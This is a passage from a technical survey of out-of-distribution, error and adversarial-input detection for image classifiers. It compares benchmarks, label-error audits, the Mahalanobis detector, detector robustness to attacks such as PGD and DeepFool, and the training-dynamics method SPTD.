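Long and colleagues divided the semantic and covariate distances into eight levels each, which gives a grid of 64 cells for about 11.6 million images. The images are spread very unevenly. The cell with the least shift of both kinds has 472,201, the cell with the most semantic and least covariate shift has 898, and the cell with the least semantic and most covariate shift is empty. Images of new classes tend to differ in style too, so a benchmark that doesn't separate the two shifts can't show which one a detector responded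 to. Long and colleagues left out the smallest cells and used an image generator to make a second set, with 5,000 images per cell in 51 styles.

They then tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet-1K. The table shows each detector's average change in AUROC, in percentage points, per level of shift.

| Detector | Semantic, ImageNet-21K | Covariate, ImageNet-21K | Semantic, generated | Covariate, generated |
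|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| ODIN | +5.3 | −0.5 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| MDS | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| KNN | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| DICE | +4.5 | −1.3 | +3.0 | −0.1 |
| ASH | +5.6 | −1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| RankFeat | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.9 | −1.0 |

The first and eighth levels are seven steps apart, so softmax confidence gained about 39 points from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. Long and colleagues report a gain of nearly 40 points for most methods, but GradNorm, which scores an input by the size of the network's gradients, gained only about 9, and RankFeat about 6.

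On ImageNet-21K, more covariate shift made new classes slightly harder to detect for every method except RankFeat. On the generated images, five of the eight detectors improved as the style became more extreme. Long and colleagues suggest that styles like "papercut" are so conspicuous that the detectors treat the style itself as out-of-distribution. GradNorm also responded more to semantic shift than softmax confidence did on the generated images, so its flat result on ImageNet-21K does not hold across datasets.

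### Does the scale measure the images or CLIP?

Long and colleagues call CLIP a "referee" because they assume its training covered everything in the benchmark. They have some evidence that the scale is not arbitrary. CLIP classifies 67.5% of ImageNet-1K test images correctly using only the semantic half of its features, compared with 70.1% using all of them. For six of the eight detectors, AUROC on ImageNet-21K rose almost linearly with the semantic level, even though those detectors ran on a classifier other than CLIP.

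But the separation is imperfect, since the covariate half still classifies 7.3% of the images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The division between class and style was also partly a choice. The benchmark treats "beach" and "snow" as semantic because they are classes in ImageNet-21K, although in many other datasets they would be background.

A larger problem is that CLIP's features, like any network's, can lose differences between two sources, so the scale misses them too. Long and colleagues suspect that GradNorm and RankFeat use low-level details that CLIP doesn't extract. If so, the two detectors' flat results reflect the scale's omissions as much as their own weakness.

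One way to check a ranking of OOD collections is to repeat it with a different model. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did this with three versions of CLIP and got similar rankings, with rank correlations of at least 0.83 on three of the four distances. The fourth, which compares images with descriptions of the known classes, was unstable, so they never used it alone. The agreement makes it unlikely that the ranking depends on one network, but three versions of the same model could share the same errors. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, also cross-checks its division of the data with several models to avoid relying on just one.

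These scales therefore measure the difference between images as a particular kind of network represents them. They help predict how similar networks will behave, but they don't measure the distance between the sources themselves. The two axes also have no common unit, so one level of style may be a bigger or smaller change than one level of class. This means the table can't show which shift affects detectors more.

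### New classes without a new look

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that recent detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift. To test this, they needed images of new classes that otherwise resembled the training data. They took them from ImageNet-21K, whose makers had used the same collection procedure as for ImageNet-1K, and removed:

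- every class above or below a known class in the hierarchy of labels, such as "frozen dessert" when "ice cream" is known
- all living things, because labels like "herbivore" cover known classes like "cattle" without the hierarchy recording it
- classes that people can't reliably tell from known ones by sight, such as a viola from a violin.

The dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes, after 20 hours of choosing classes by hand and a six-hour review of the images. The table gives average AUROCs, in percent, over 13 convolutional networks. The first two columns of figures use ordinary ImageNet photographs as the images to accept. The last uses ImageNet-R, which shows known classes as paintings, toys and other renditions.

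| Detector | OpenImage-O, from another source | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against renditions of known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |

On OpenImage-O, the newer methods beat softmax confidence by 3.3 to 5.5 points, but on ImageNet-OOD, none of the eight newer methods tested beat it by as much as one point. Figures below 50 in the last column mean that a detector rated paintings of known classes as more likely to be out-of-distribution than photographs of unknown classes.

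Even small changes to an image affected the detectors' scores. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich that the classifier labelled correctly. The classifier remained 98% confident, but ViM ranked the photograph as more in-distribution than 99% of ImageNet-OOD before the zoom and only 62% after it. The researchers also ran the detectors on networks with random weights, which have learned no training distribution and should therefore give results at chance. The detectors still tended to flag blurred photographs and accept noisy ones, so part of what they measure doesn't come from training.

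These results are compatible with those of Long and colleagues. In the Incremental Shift benchmark, the images a detector should accept were all ordinary ImageNet photographs, and style varied only among the images it should flag. Such a test doesn't penalize a detector for wrongly flagging paintings of known classes. To find this fault, a benchmark has to include known classes with a changed appearance, and its designers have to decide in advance whether the detector should accept them.

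*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024), a second study that separated the two shifts, found another way benchmarks can overstate a detector's performance. It examined Outlier Exposure, which trains a network on sample outliers. The method was nearly perfect on several small benchmarks but struggled at the scale of ImageNet. The study traced most of the method's earlier success to overlap between the training outliers and the test outliers.

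*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) narrows the semantic gap further by splitting closely related ImageNet classes into in-distribution and OOD sets. For example, dalmatians are in-distribution and Great Pyrenees dogs are OOD. Drawing both sets from one dataset limits covariate shift.

### Changes in light and camera

Physical settings such as lighting and shutter speed provide a scale for shift that doesn't depend on another model's features. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 TinyImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one repeatedly. They turned two ceiling lamps on or off and varied the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. Each picture keeps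 its class and the exact settings are recorded, so researchers don't have to estimate the shift.

The settings still don't determine which photographs a detector should flag. Some stayed clear, while others lost the details that a classifier needs. Their scores from three detectors, including softmax confidence, spread across the whole range between those of ordinary images and those of images of new classes. Baek and colleagues conclude that calling all of these photographs in-distribution, or all of them OOD, is a mistake.

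They prefer a model-specific label, which counts a shifted photograph as OOD if the model misclassifies it. This gives each photograph a definite label, but the label depends on the model, as Viviers and colleagues objected. The approach also makes OOD detection much more like detecting ordinary mistakes.

### Several measurements instead of one

A single scale may be too simple. Jaziri and colleagues proved that one score can't separate some shifts from each other, though they also found that different detectors ranked kinds of shift in much the same order. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, mirrored images and images altered by Goodfellow and colleagues' attack scored close to ordinary ones, while images of butterflies and handwritten digits scored further away.

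Their alternative, DISC, uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images like those in its training set. DISC compares each input with the model's output at several stages of noise removal and records several statistics each time, which together form a profile of the input. One of these statistics, structural similarity, separated mirrored and partly blacked-out images from ordinary ones. Another, perceptual similarity, worked better for other kinds of shift.

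On image and tabular data, DISC matched or beat the best existing detectors and could also classify the type of shift. Knowing the type helps engineers choose a response, since they may want to discard a corrupted image but collect more examples of a new class. However, someone must first define the types and supply examples of each.

### Known classes in OOD test sets

A finer scale doesn't help if the images a benchmark treats as OOD contain known classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 random images from each of 12 test sets used as OOD for ImageNet-1K. It counted an image as OOD only if no ImageNet-1K class appeared anywhere in it, even in the background. Among the clear cases, 59.5% of images in the Places test set were in-distribution, as were 57.0% in Species and 20.2% in ImageNet-O. In the two cleanest sets, the figures were 4.9% and 2.5%.

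Some of these errors affected entire classes. Places included "hayfield", although "hay" is an ImageNet class, and the largest group in Species was fungi, most of which belong under "mushroom". Other errors were incidental, like the zebras among the striped textures.

These errors count against good detectors. If 57 of 100 images labelled OOD contain a known class, a perfect detector accepts those 57 and flags the other 43, so its measured detection rate is only 43%. In one photograph of a flying fox, a strong network confidently recognised oranges in the background, which counted as a miss. A weaker network mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which counted as a success. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent misses on Species contained a known class.

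Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), and checked all 5,879 of its images themselves. They report results for each of its 64 classes. When set to flag 5% of ordinary images, their best detector missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often confused with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. A network trained on more classes recognised 92% of the fur seals, so the photographs contain the information needed to identify them.

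They also tested simple artificial images. With one network, ViM accepted every plain black, white and grey image as in-distribution, though a covered or broken camera might produce such images. Most people would call them far OOD, so being far from the training data doesn't always make an input easy to detect.

### Errors in ordinary test labels

Researchers have done similar audits of ordinary labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels were unlikely according to a trained model's predictions. Five people reviewed each flagged example, except in the largest sets, where only a sample was reviewed. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, 3.3% of labels were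 wrong, which is a lower bound because nobody reviewed the examples that the algorithm didn't flag.

The reviewers rejected 2,916 ImageNet labels. For 1,428 of those images, about half, a majority agreed on a particular replacement. For 597 they accepted both labels, for 293 they accepted neither, and for 598 there was no majority. Correcting the labels did not change how models ranked on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, although Northcutt and colleagues calculated that a modest increase in label errors would.

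Later audits found more errors. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use as its test set. They found that about 12% of the labels were wrong and that 33.3% of the images showed more than one class. The annotators had to revise their rules as they went. They stopped labelling every visible object when they found that the labels depended on how far each person zoomed in. They also had to decide whether to label a toy gun as a gun.

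Another 3.8% of the images contained no ImageNet class. Those images are OOD if OOD means semantic shift, but benchmarks built on ImageNet count them as in-distribution.

Two careful audits can also disagree. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared this relabelling with one from 2020. By Guo's count, 11.1% of labels were wrong according to this relabelling and 15.7% according to the 2020 one, and the two agreed on whether a label was right for 86% of images. These figures imply that only about 6% of images had labels that were wrong according to both.

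Label errors are also concentrated among the images that classifiers get wrong. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in Guo's main group got wrong, 61% had a wrong label. A benchmark designer who filters for images that every model fails on may therefore collect bad labels instead of hard pictures. But in ImageNet-A, where people hand-picked clear images after the filtering, one annotator's labels put the label error rate at 10%, no higher than in ImageNet.

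| Test set | Question | Share that failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Is the label right? | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Is the label right? | 0.5% |
| ImageNet | Is the label right? | 6% to 16%, depending on the audit |
| OpenImage-O | Is every known class absent? | 4.9% |
| ImageNet-O | Is every known class absent? | 20.2% |
| Species | Is every known class absent? | 57.0% |
| Places | Is every known class absent? | 59.5% |

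Whether an image is misclassified is thus almost always clear for digits but much less clear for ImageNet. The OOD sets mostly did worse, partly because confirming that an image is OOD requires ruling out all 1,000 classes, whereas confirming a label requires looking for only one. Any doubt about what belongs to those 1,000 classes also makes the OOD label doubtful.

The remaining disagreement is about whether to include living things. Bitterwolf and colleagues took 35 of NINCO's 64 classes from a collection of living species, after checking each class against biological definitions. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky excluded all living things from ImageNet-OOD because they considered the labels too ambiguous. Both teams checked their images by hand, but this exclusion would remove more than half of NINCO's classes.

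## Experiments that use one detector for errors, shift and attacks

If misclassified inputs, OOD inputs and attacks all affected a network in the same way, one detector could catch all three, and the disputes over definitions would matter less. Some researchers have built a single detector for several kinds of input, and others have run existing detectors on inputs those detectors weren't designed for.

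### Distance to the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed one method for both OOD and adversarial images. Softmax confidence can be high for an input that lies far from every training example, as long as it also lies far from the boundaries between classes. They therefore measured how far an input's features lie from those of the nearest class. If φ(x) is the list of features for input x, the score is

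M(x) = max over classes c of −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average of the training features in class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary around their class averages and which of them vary together. The part after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The detector flags inputs with a low M(x), which are far from even the nearest class average.

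The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the class average, relative to the usual spread in that direction. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. An input 3 units from the average along the first feature has a squared distance of (3/3)² = 1, which is ordinary. An input 3 units away along the second has a squared distance of (3/0.5)² = 36, which is extreme, even though both inputs are the same Euclidean distance from the average.

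The formula assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. If so, the probability of each class given the features has the same form as softmax, so the assumption is plausible for a network trained with softmax. Lee and colleagues also found that labelling each image by the nearest class average was about as accurate as using the network's own labels.

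They added a step before scoring that shifts an image's pixels slightly in the direction that raises M(x), which widened the gap between ordinary and OOD images. They also calculated the score at several layers of the network and took a weighted sum. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, softmax confidence detected 32% of the OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate, the distance alone detected 55%, and the distance with both additions detected 96%.

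But for their main results, Lee and colleagues tuned the layer weights and the size of the pixel shift on images from the same OOD collection they were going to test. They also tuned them on ordinary images and copies altered with FGSM, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. The table shows the resulting detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Training data | OOD images | Tuned on that OOD collection | Tuned on FGSM images |
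|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 91.9% | 41.9% |

When Lee and colleagues tuned their detector on attacked images, it worked on OOD images from TinyImageNet for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but it missed more than half of the house-number images for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Softmax confidence did worse, catching about 20% of them. If attacked and OOD images were one category, tuning on one kind should work for the other. To detect attacks, Lee and colleagues tuned the detector again, using examples of the attack in question or of FGSM. They did not test it on ordinary mistakes. Their framework is therefore one method for building detectors that differ according to the examples used for tuning.

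### One boundary for four kinds of faulty input

Gorbett and Blanchard, in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, trained a single detector on images that were misclassified, OOD, adversarial or corrupted by faults such as blur and noise. The detector was a linear support vector machine, which leaves as wide a gap as possible between faulty and correctly labelled images. For CIFAR-10, its inputs were the ten softmax values, sorted by size, and 2,048 features from the network's last layer before the logits.

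The experiments used equal numbers of faulty images and images the network classified correctly, and included an attacked or corrupted image only if the network got it wrong. On the combined set, the detector's AUROC was 96.9% for CIFAR-10, 93.1% for TinyImageNet and 94.1% for ImageNet, compared with 92.5%, 88.6% and 88.1% for softmax confidence. The headline figures of 97.3% for CIFAR-10 and 95.7% for TinyImageNet come from networks already trained on sample outliers.

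Nearly all the improvement was on shifted and attacked images. When trained only to detect ordinary mistakes, the detector had an AUROC of 93.9% on CIFAR-10, against 93.0% for softmax confidence. On TinyImageNet it did slightly worse, at 84.7% against 86.0%.

Gorbett and Blanchard then trained new linear detectors to tell the kinds of faulty image apart. These separated FGSM images from ordinary mistakes perfectly, and even the hardest pair, corrupted images and images of unknown classes, had an AUROC of 93.5%. Softmax confidence barely separated any pair, with AUROCs between 52% and 68%. The different kinds have similar confidence scores, but in 2,058 dimensions they occupy different regions on the same side of a boundary. A single detector can therefore catch all of them even if they have little in common.

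Gorbett and Blanchard's detector did worse on kinds of input left out of its training. Its AUROC fell from 99.9% to 82.2% on FGSM images, from 99.8% to 95.2% on corrupted images, and from 100% to 98.7% on house numbers when each was left out. The network's average confidence on images made with projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated form of FGSM, was close to 100%, higher than on photographs it labelled correctly, while its confidence on the other faulty images was lower. Gorbett and Blanchard concluded that PGD images "will need their own model". They also expected that an attacker who targeted the last-layer features could defeat their detector.

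### A comparison across sources of failure

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, asked whether specialised scores beat softmax confidence when a test includes many sources of error. They compared scores from research on mistakes, OOD detection and uncertainty, using twelve on convolutional networks and nine on vision transformers. The six training datasets included wildlife photographs and tissue slides. The test images included ordinary and corrupted images, unknown classes, and unfamiliar members of known classes (such as a new species of ape for a classifier of apes and bears), but no attacks.

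They measured performance by the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. To calculate it, we accept the inputs one by one, starting with the most trusted, and after each one record the share of wrong answers among those accepted so far. The AURC is the average of these shares. For the ten invented digit-classifier inputs in the earlier threshold example, the shares are 0, 0, 33, 25, 20, 33, 29, 38, 33 and 40%, which average 25%. A score that ranked all six correct answers first would have an AURC of 11%.

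AUROC can be misleading here because some methods retrain the classifier. If retraining adds mistakes that are easy to spot, AUROC can rise even though users receive more wrong answers. AURC depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking.

The table shows the AURC for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. Every accepted answer for an image from an unknown class is wrong, so if half the test images are from unknown classes, even a perfect confidence score has an AURC of about 15%.

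| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unfamiliar members of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Unknown classes, CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| Unknown classes, TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| Unknown classes, house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The Mahalanobis distance helped with two of the three collections of unknown classes and did worse everywhere else. On unfamiliar members of known classes, its average error rate was more than twice as high. Across all the collections, no method beat the softmax baselines over the whole range of failures. Methods from OOD research did consistently better only when the unknown classes came from a very different setting.

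Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding may have put softmax confidence at a disadvantage in earlier comparisons. Computers usually store numbers with 32 bits, which can round a confidence just below 1 to exactly 1, so many of the most confident answers tie. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting ordinary mistakes from 85.9% to 94.9% without changing the network or the method, a bigger gain than many papers report for a new detector.

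### OOD detectors under attack

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 OOD detectors on images altered to fool the classifier. They altered the images with FGSM, PGD, a version of PGD that makes visible changes within a small patch, and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary. The table shows the AUROC of five detectors for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

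| Detector | FGSM | PGD | PGD in a patch | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 70.5% | 4.1% | 22.2% | 60.8% |
| Largest logit | 74.2% | 0.1% | 10.7% | 63.4% |
| Distance to nearby training examples | 68.4% | 55.7% | 48.4% | 58.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 52.9% | 99.95% | 90.0% | 49.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 73.3% | 95.2% | 51.0% | 65.1% |

Against PGD, 12 of the 16 detectors had an AUROC of about 5% or less, far worse than guessing. The attacked images almost always looked more in-distribution than the clean ones, which fits the near-100% confidence that Gorbett and Blanchard saw. Someone who knew that every attack would be PGD could reverse the largest-logit score and get an AUROC of 99.9%, but the reversed score would get only 26% on FGSM images, which come from the same kind of gradient calculation.

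The Mahalanobis distance detected PGD attacks almost perfectly but did no better than chance against DeepFool. Its results also depended on the network and data. For a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 84.5% for PGD, 79.2% for FGSM and 79.6% for DeepFool. Lee and colleagues had reported 99.9% for FGSM on CIFAR-10, after tuning their layer weights on FGSM images. This tuning probably explains part of the gap, but the networks also differed.

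Lorenz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of robustness for an OOD detector. The detector can flag altered images that fool the classifier, which is what they tested, or it can stay correct when someone alters an image to fool the detector itself. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) studied the second kind in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks* and found that several standard detectors, including softmax confidence and the Mahalanobis distance, failed under changes of 1/255 per pixel.

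A single yes-or-no verdict can't satisfy both of these requirements. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog by 1/255 per pixel and the classifier then labels it a cat. Lorenz and colleagues want the detector to flag it. Chen and colleagues hold that a change too small to alter the meaning of an image can't alter its source either, so the photograph is still in-distribution and the detector should accept it. An engineer could use two detectors, one for out-of-distribution inputs and one for attacks, but would then be treating them as separate problems.

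Lorenz and colleagues tried to sharpen the definition by adding that an attack changes which parts of an image the classifier relies on. They checked this with Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map of the influential areas. Many heat maps changed, but images attacked with DeepFool often had maps very similar to those of the originals. Applied strictly, the condition would exclude some successful attacks.

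Their paper also sets out four levels of testing:

1. Use strong attacks with settings that don't weaken them. FGSM is too weak because it takes only one step.
2. Use several networks and realistic data such as ImageNet.
3. Work out how the detector would counter an attack on itself.
4. Try attacks that adapt to the detector.

They want every new OOD detector to pass at least the first level, and they do not regard the fourth as the ultimate goal for such detectors. That is reasonable for a tool sold only to detect out-of-distribution inputs, but a tool sold as a defence needs to pass the fourth level, because passing the first shows only that it catches some known attacks that don't take the detector into account.

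### Flagging whatever the classifier gets wrong

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, proposed dropping the distinction between errors, shift and attacks. They call the set of inputs that a classifier labels correctly its scope, and they want a detector to flag every input x outside it, where f(x) ≠ y. This applies whether x is an ordinary photograph, one from outside the training distribution or one made by an attacker. They argue that most people who build OOD detectors want to prevent wrong answers, and use OOD inputs as a stand-in for inputs the classifier gets wrong.

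One of their examples shows why the stand-in is hard to define. They brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, and at the second step the classifier's accuracy had fallen by about 13% but was still above 80%. It is not obvious whether a detector should flag all of these images as OOD, but anyone with the labels can list the ones the classifier got wrong.

Guérin and colleagues then asked how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They used two networks and three training datasets, and paired each dataset with nine OOD sets covering unknown classes, changes in appearance and attacks, for 54 scenarios. Because they knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a detector that flagged exactly those. Even when the OOD images belonged to unknown classes, this detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most scenarios, and it did worse for changes in appearance and attacks.

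To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a classifier mislabels 800 of 10,000 ordinary images and is also given 10,000 images of unknown classes, all of which it must get wrong. A perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,800 errors, or 93%, but none of the 800 on ordinary images. If the second set instead contains blurred images of known classes, and the classifier mislabels 3,000 of them, the detector catches 3,000 of 3,800 errors, or 79%. It also rejects the 7,000 blurred images that the classifier labeled correctly.

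These percentages depend heavily on how many OOD images the test contains. With 100 images of unknown classes instead of 10,000, the same perfect detector would catch 100 of 900 errors, or 11%. A system that rarely receives OOD inputs would gain much less from OOD detection than the 54 scenarios suggest.

The choice of target also changed how detectors ranked. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors, and Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of OOD images. It draws boxes around the features of the training examples and flags anything outside them. Leaving out training images that the classifier mislabels makes the boxes tighter, which raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with little effect on false alarms.

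### Uncertain, unusual or foreign

In their 2025 critique of OOD detection, Li and colleagues agreed with Guérin and colleagues that the usual scores don't match the stated goal. Guérin and colleagues would keep the scores and change the goal, but Li and colleagues think that whether an input comes from another source is a legitimate question and that researchers need methods that address it. In their view, the Mahalanobis distance doesn't address it any more than softmax confidence does, because the distance measures only how unusual the features are.

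One test used ImageNet photographs that contain several known classes. A network is often unsure how to label these, although they come from the training distribution. Uncertainty scores had an AUROC of only about 60% at separating them from images of unknown classes. This is a failure at OOD detection, but flagging a photograph with a doubtful label may still be useful to someone who wants to avoid wrong answers.

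Another test used a network trained on a collection called Multi-NLI to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the threshold for uncertainty scores was set to accept 95% of ordinary examples, more than 95% of examples from a different collection, SNLI, also passed. Li and colleagues counted these as misses. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the network could have labelled many of these examples correctly, and an error-based test would count accepting those as a success.

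Changing the target does not fix every failure, because a detector that relies on confidence misses a confidently mislabelled airplane under either target. The features may also lack the information needed to tell OOD images from ordinary ones. To measure this, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both kinds of image, although a real designer wouldn't have the OOD images. Even with the largest network, trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect. They treat that shortfall as an error that no detector using those features can remove.

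Li and colleagues also questioned the Mahalanobis distance's assumption that features follow a Gaussian distribution. Lee and colleagues had found that accounting for the spread of the features worked better than ordinary distance on CIFAR-10. Using ImageNet features, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured spread with an equal spread in every direction. As they did so, the Gaussian model fitted the training data steadily worse but detected OOD images steadily better.

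One remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues used keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Gorbett and Blanchard's detector has a similar weakness because it also learned from examples of the inputs it was meant to detect.

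Li and colleagues also tested a remedy that trains the network to be uncertain about sample outliers. It improved detection of most unknown classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed. They therefore advise designers to decide whether a classifier should cope with a shift or detect it, because training for one can harm the other.

### What each target gains and loses

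The error-based target makes a detector easier to test. Given a classifier and a correct label, anyone can work out whether the detector should have flagged an input, and flagging an ordinary mistake counts as a success instead of a false alarm. Users also get more answers, because the detector may accept an unusual input, such as a pencil sketch, that the classifier labels correctly.

However, as Viviers and colleagues objected, the list of inputs to flag changes with every classifier. In the experiments of Lorenz and colleagues, FGSM with the same budget succeeded 93% of the time against a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 75% of the time against a newer network. A detector for the newer network would have to accept more of the altered images. Each time engineers retrain the classifier, they have to identify its errors again and retest the detector. A definition based on the source of the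 inputs doesn't change with the classifier.

The error-based target also excludes failed attacks, such as an altered photograph of a cat that the classifier still labels correctly. That suits a user who only wants the right label, but a security team would want to know that someone is probing the system, since the next attempt may succeed.

A classifier can be right by luck about an unknown class if the correct label is on its list. Guérin and colleagues say that it can never be right about such a class, but that is true only if the correct label is missing. Suppose a classifier labels chest X-rays "healthy" or "ill", and the hospital starts to see a disease that was absent from training. "Ill" is the correct label for all these patients. If the classifier's labels for them are in effect coin tosses, about half will be right, and under the error-based target the detector should accept that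 half, even though a doctor would want a warning about every patient with the new disease.

In this example, a perfect error detector would also make the classifier perfect, because there are only two labels and the hospital could reverse every flagged answer. It is easy to check whether a detector flags exactly the errors, but building one that does can be as hard as perfect classification, so real detectors have to estimate how likely an error is. A detector that estimated a 50% chance of error for patients with the new disease would flag all of them, including those the classifier got right by luck.

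To check such an estimate, someone must choose the group of inputs over which to count errors. The classifier may be wrong on 2% of all X-rays but 50% of those from patients with the new disease. For attacks, the error rate depends on what the attacker may change and how many attempts they get. Using errors as the target therefore determines which test inputs the detector should flag, but designers must still choose which shifts and attacks to include. Jaeger and colleagues used errors as the target throughout but reported each kind of shift separately, so they could see that the Mahalanobis distance helped with some unknown classes and hurt elsewhere.

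## Detection from changes in predictions during training

Most of the detectors described so far use only the finished network. Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics (SPTD), which Rabanser and colleagues designed to catch ordinary mistakes, also uses copies of the network saved earlier in training. It needs no examples of OOD inputs or attacks, and engineers can add it to an existing classifier without retraining if they kept those copies.

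### How SPTD scores an input

A network learns in many small steps. At each step, the training program picks a random batch of labelled examples and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce its error on them, a procedure known as stochastic gradient descent. Engineers usually save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. Let f₁, …, f_T be the checkpoints in order, with f_T the finished network. For an input x, SPTD compares each checkpoint's label with the final one:

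a_t = 0 if f_t(x) = f_T(x), and a_t = 1 otherwise.

It then adds up the disagreements and gives later ones more weight:

g(x) = Σ v_t a_t, where v_t = (t/T)^k.

The classifier withholds its answer if g(x) is above a threshold. The designer chooses k, which determines how much more late disagreements count than early ones. If k = 0, all disagreements count equally, and if k is very large, only the last few matter.

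With five checkpoints and k = 2, the weights are 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 and 1. The last checkpoint is the finished network, so its prediction always matches the final one. Its weight is therefore never added, and the highest possible score is 1.20. The table applies these weights to four invented inputs to a digit classifier.

| Input | Labels at the five checkpoints | Disagreements at | Score g |
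|---|---|---|---|
| Clear handwritten 4 | 9, 9, 4, 4, 4 | 1 and 2 | 0.20 |
| Untidy handwritten 4 | 9, 9, 4, 4, 9 | 3 and 4 | 1.00 |
| Printed letter K | 4, 1, 7, 4, 8 | 1 to 4 | 1.20 |
| Printed letter B | 3, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 1 | 0.04 |

The two handwritten digits have two disagreements each, but those of the untidy 4 come later and score five times as much. With a threshold of 0.5, SPTD correctly accepts the clear 4 and rejects both the untidy 4 and the K. It also accepts the letter B, which has the lowest score because the network's prediction became "8" early in training and stayed there. SPTD can't distinguish a mistake that every late checkpoint shares from a correct answer.

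In their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 experiments, Rabanser and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every 50 batches of 128 images, which gave about 1,600 checkpoints, and set k to 2. The highest possible score is about 533. An input whose predicted label differs from its final label throughout the first half of training, but not afterward, scores 67, while one whose predicted label differs throughout the last tenth scores 144.

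The weights are based on earlier findings that networks learn easy training examples early and hard ones late. Rabanser and colleagues assumed the same would hold for new inputs, and their measurements supported this. On average, the predictions for correctly classified test images soon settled on the final label, as they did for correctly classified training images. The predictions for misclassified images kept changing, often until close to the end of training.

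They also tried counting every label change between neighbouring checkpoints and measuring how much the network's confidence varied over training. Both scores ranked inputs less well than disagreement with the final label.

*Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of the method, which used a different score and threshold and accepted inputs with high scores. Applying its threshold rule to scores from the 2025 formula would therefore reject the stable inputs and keep the unstable ones.

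### A bound on how training examples behave

Rabanser and colleagues also derived the score in a second way. Training on two different datasets can produce the same network, especially if both come from the same source. Rabanser and colleagues reasoned that a network is probably right about an input if training on a dataset containing that input could have produced the same network. They therefore looked for a sign that an input does not behave like a training example.

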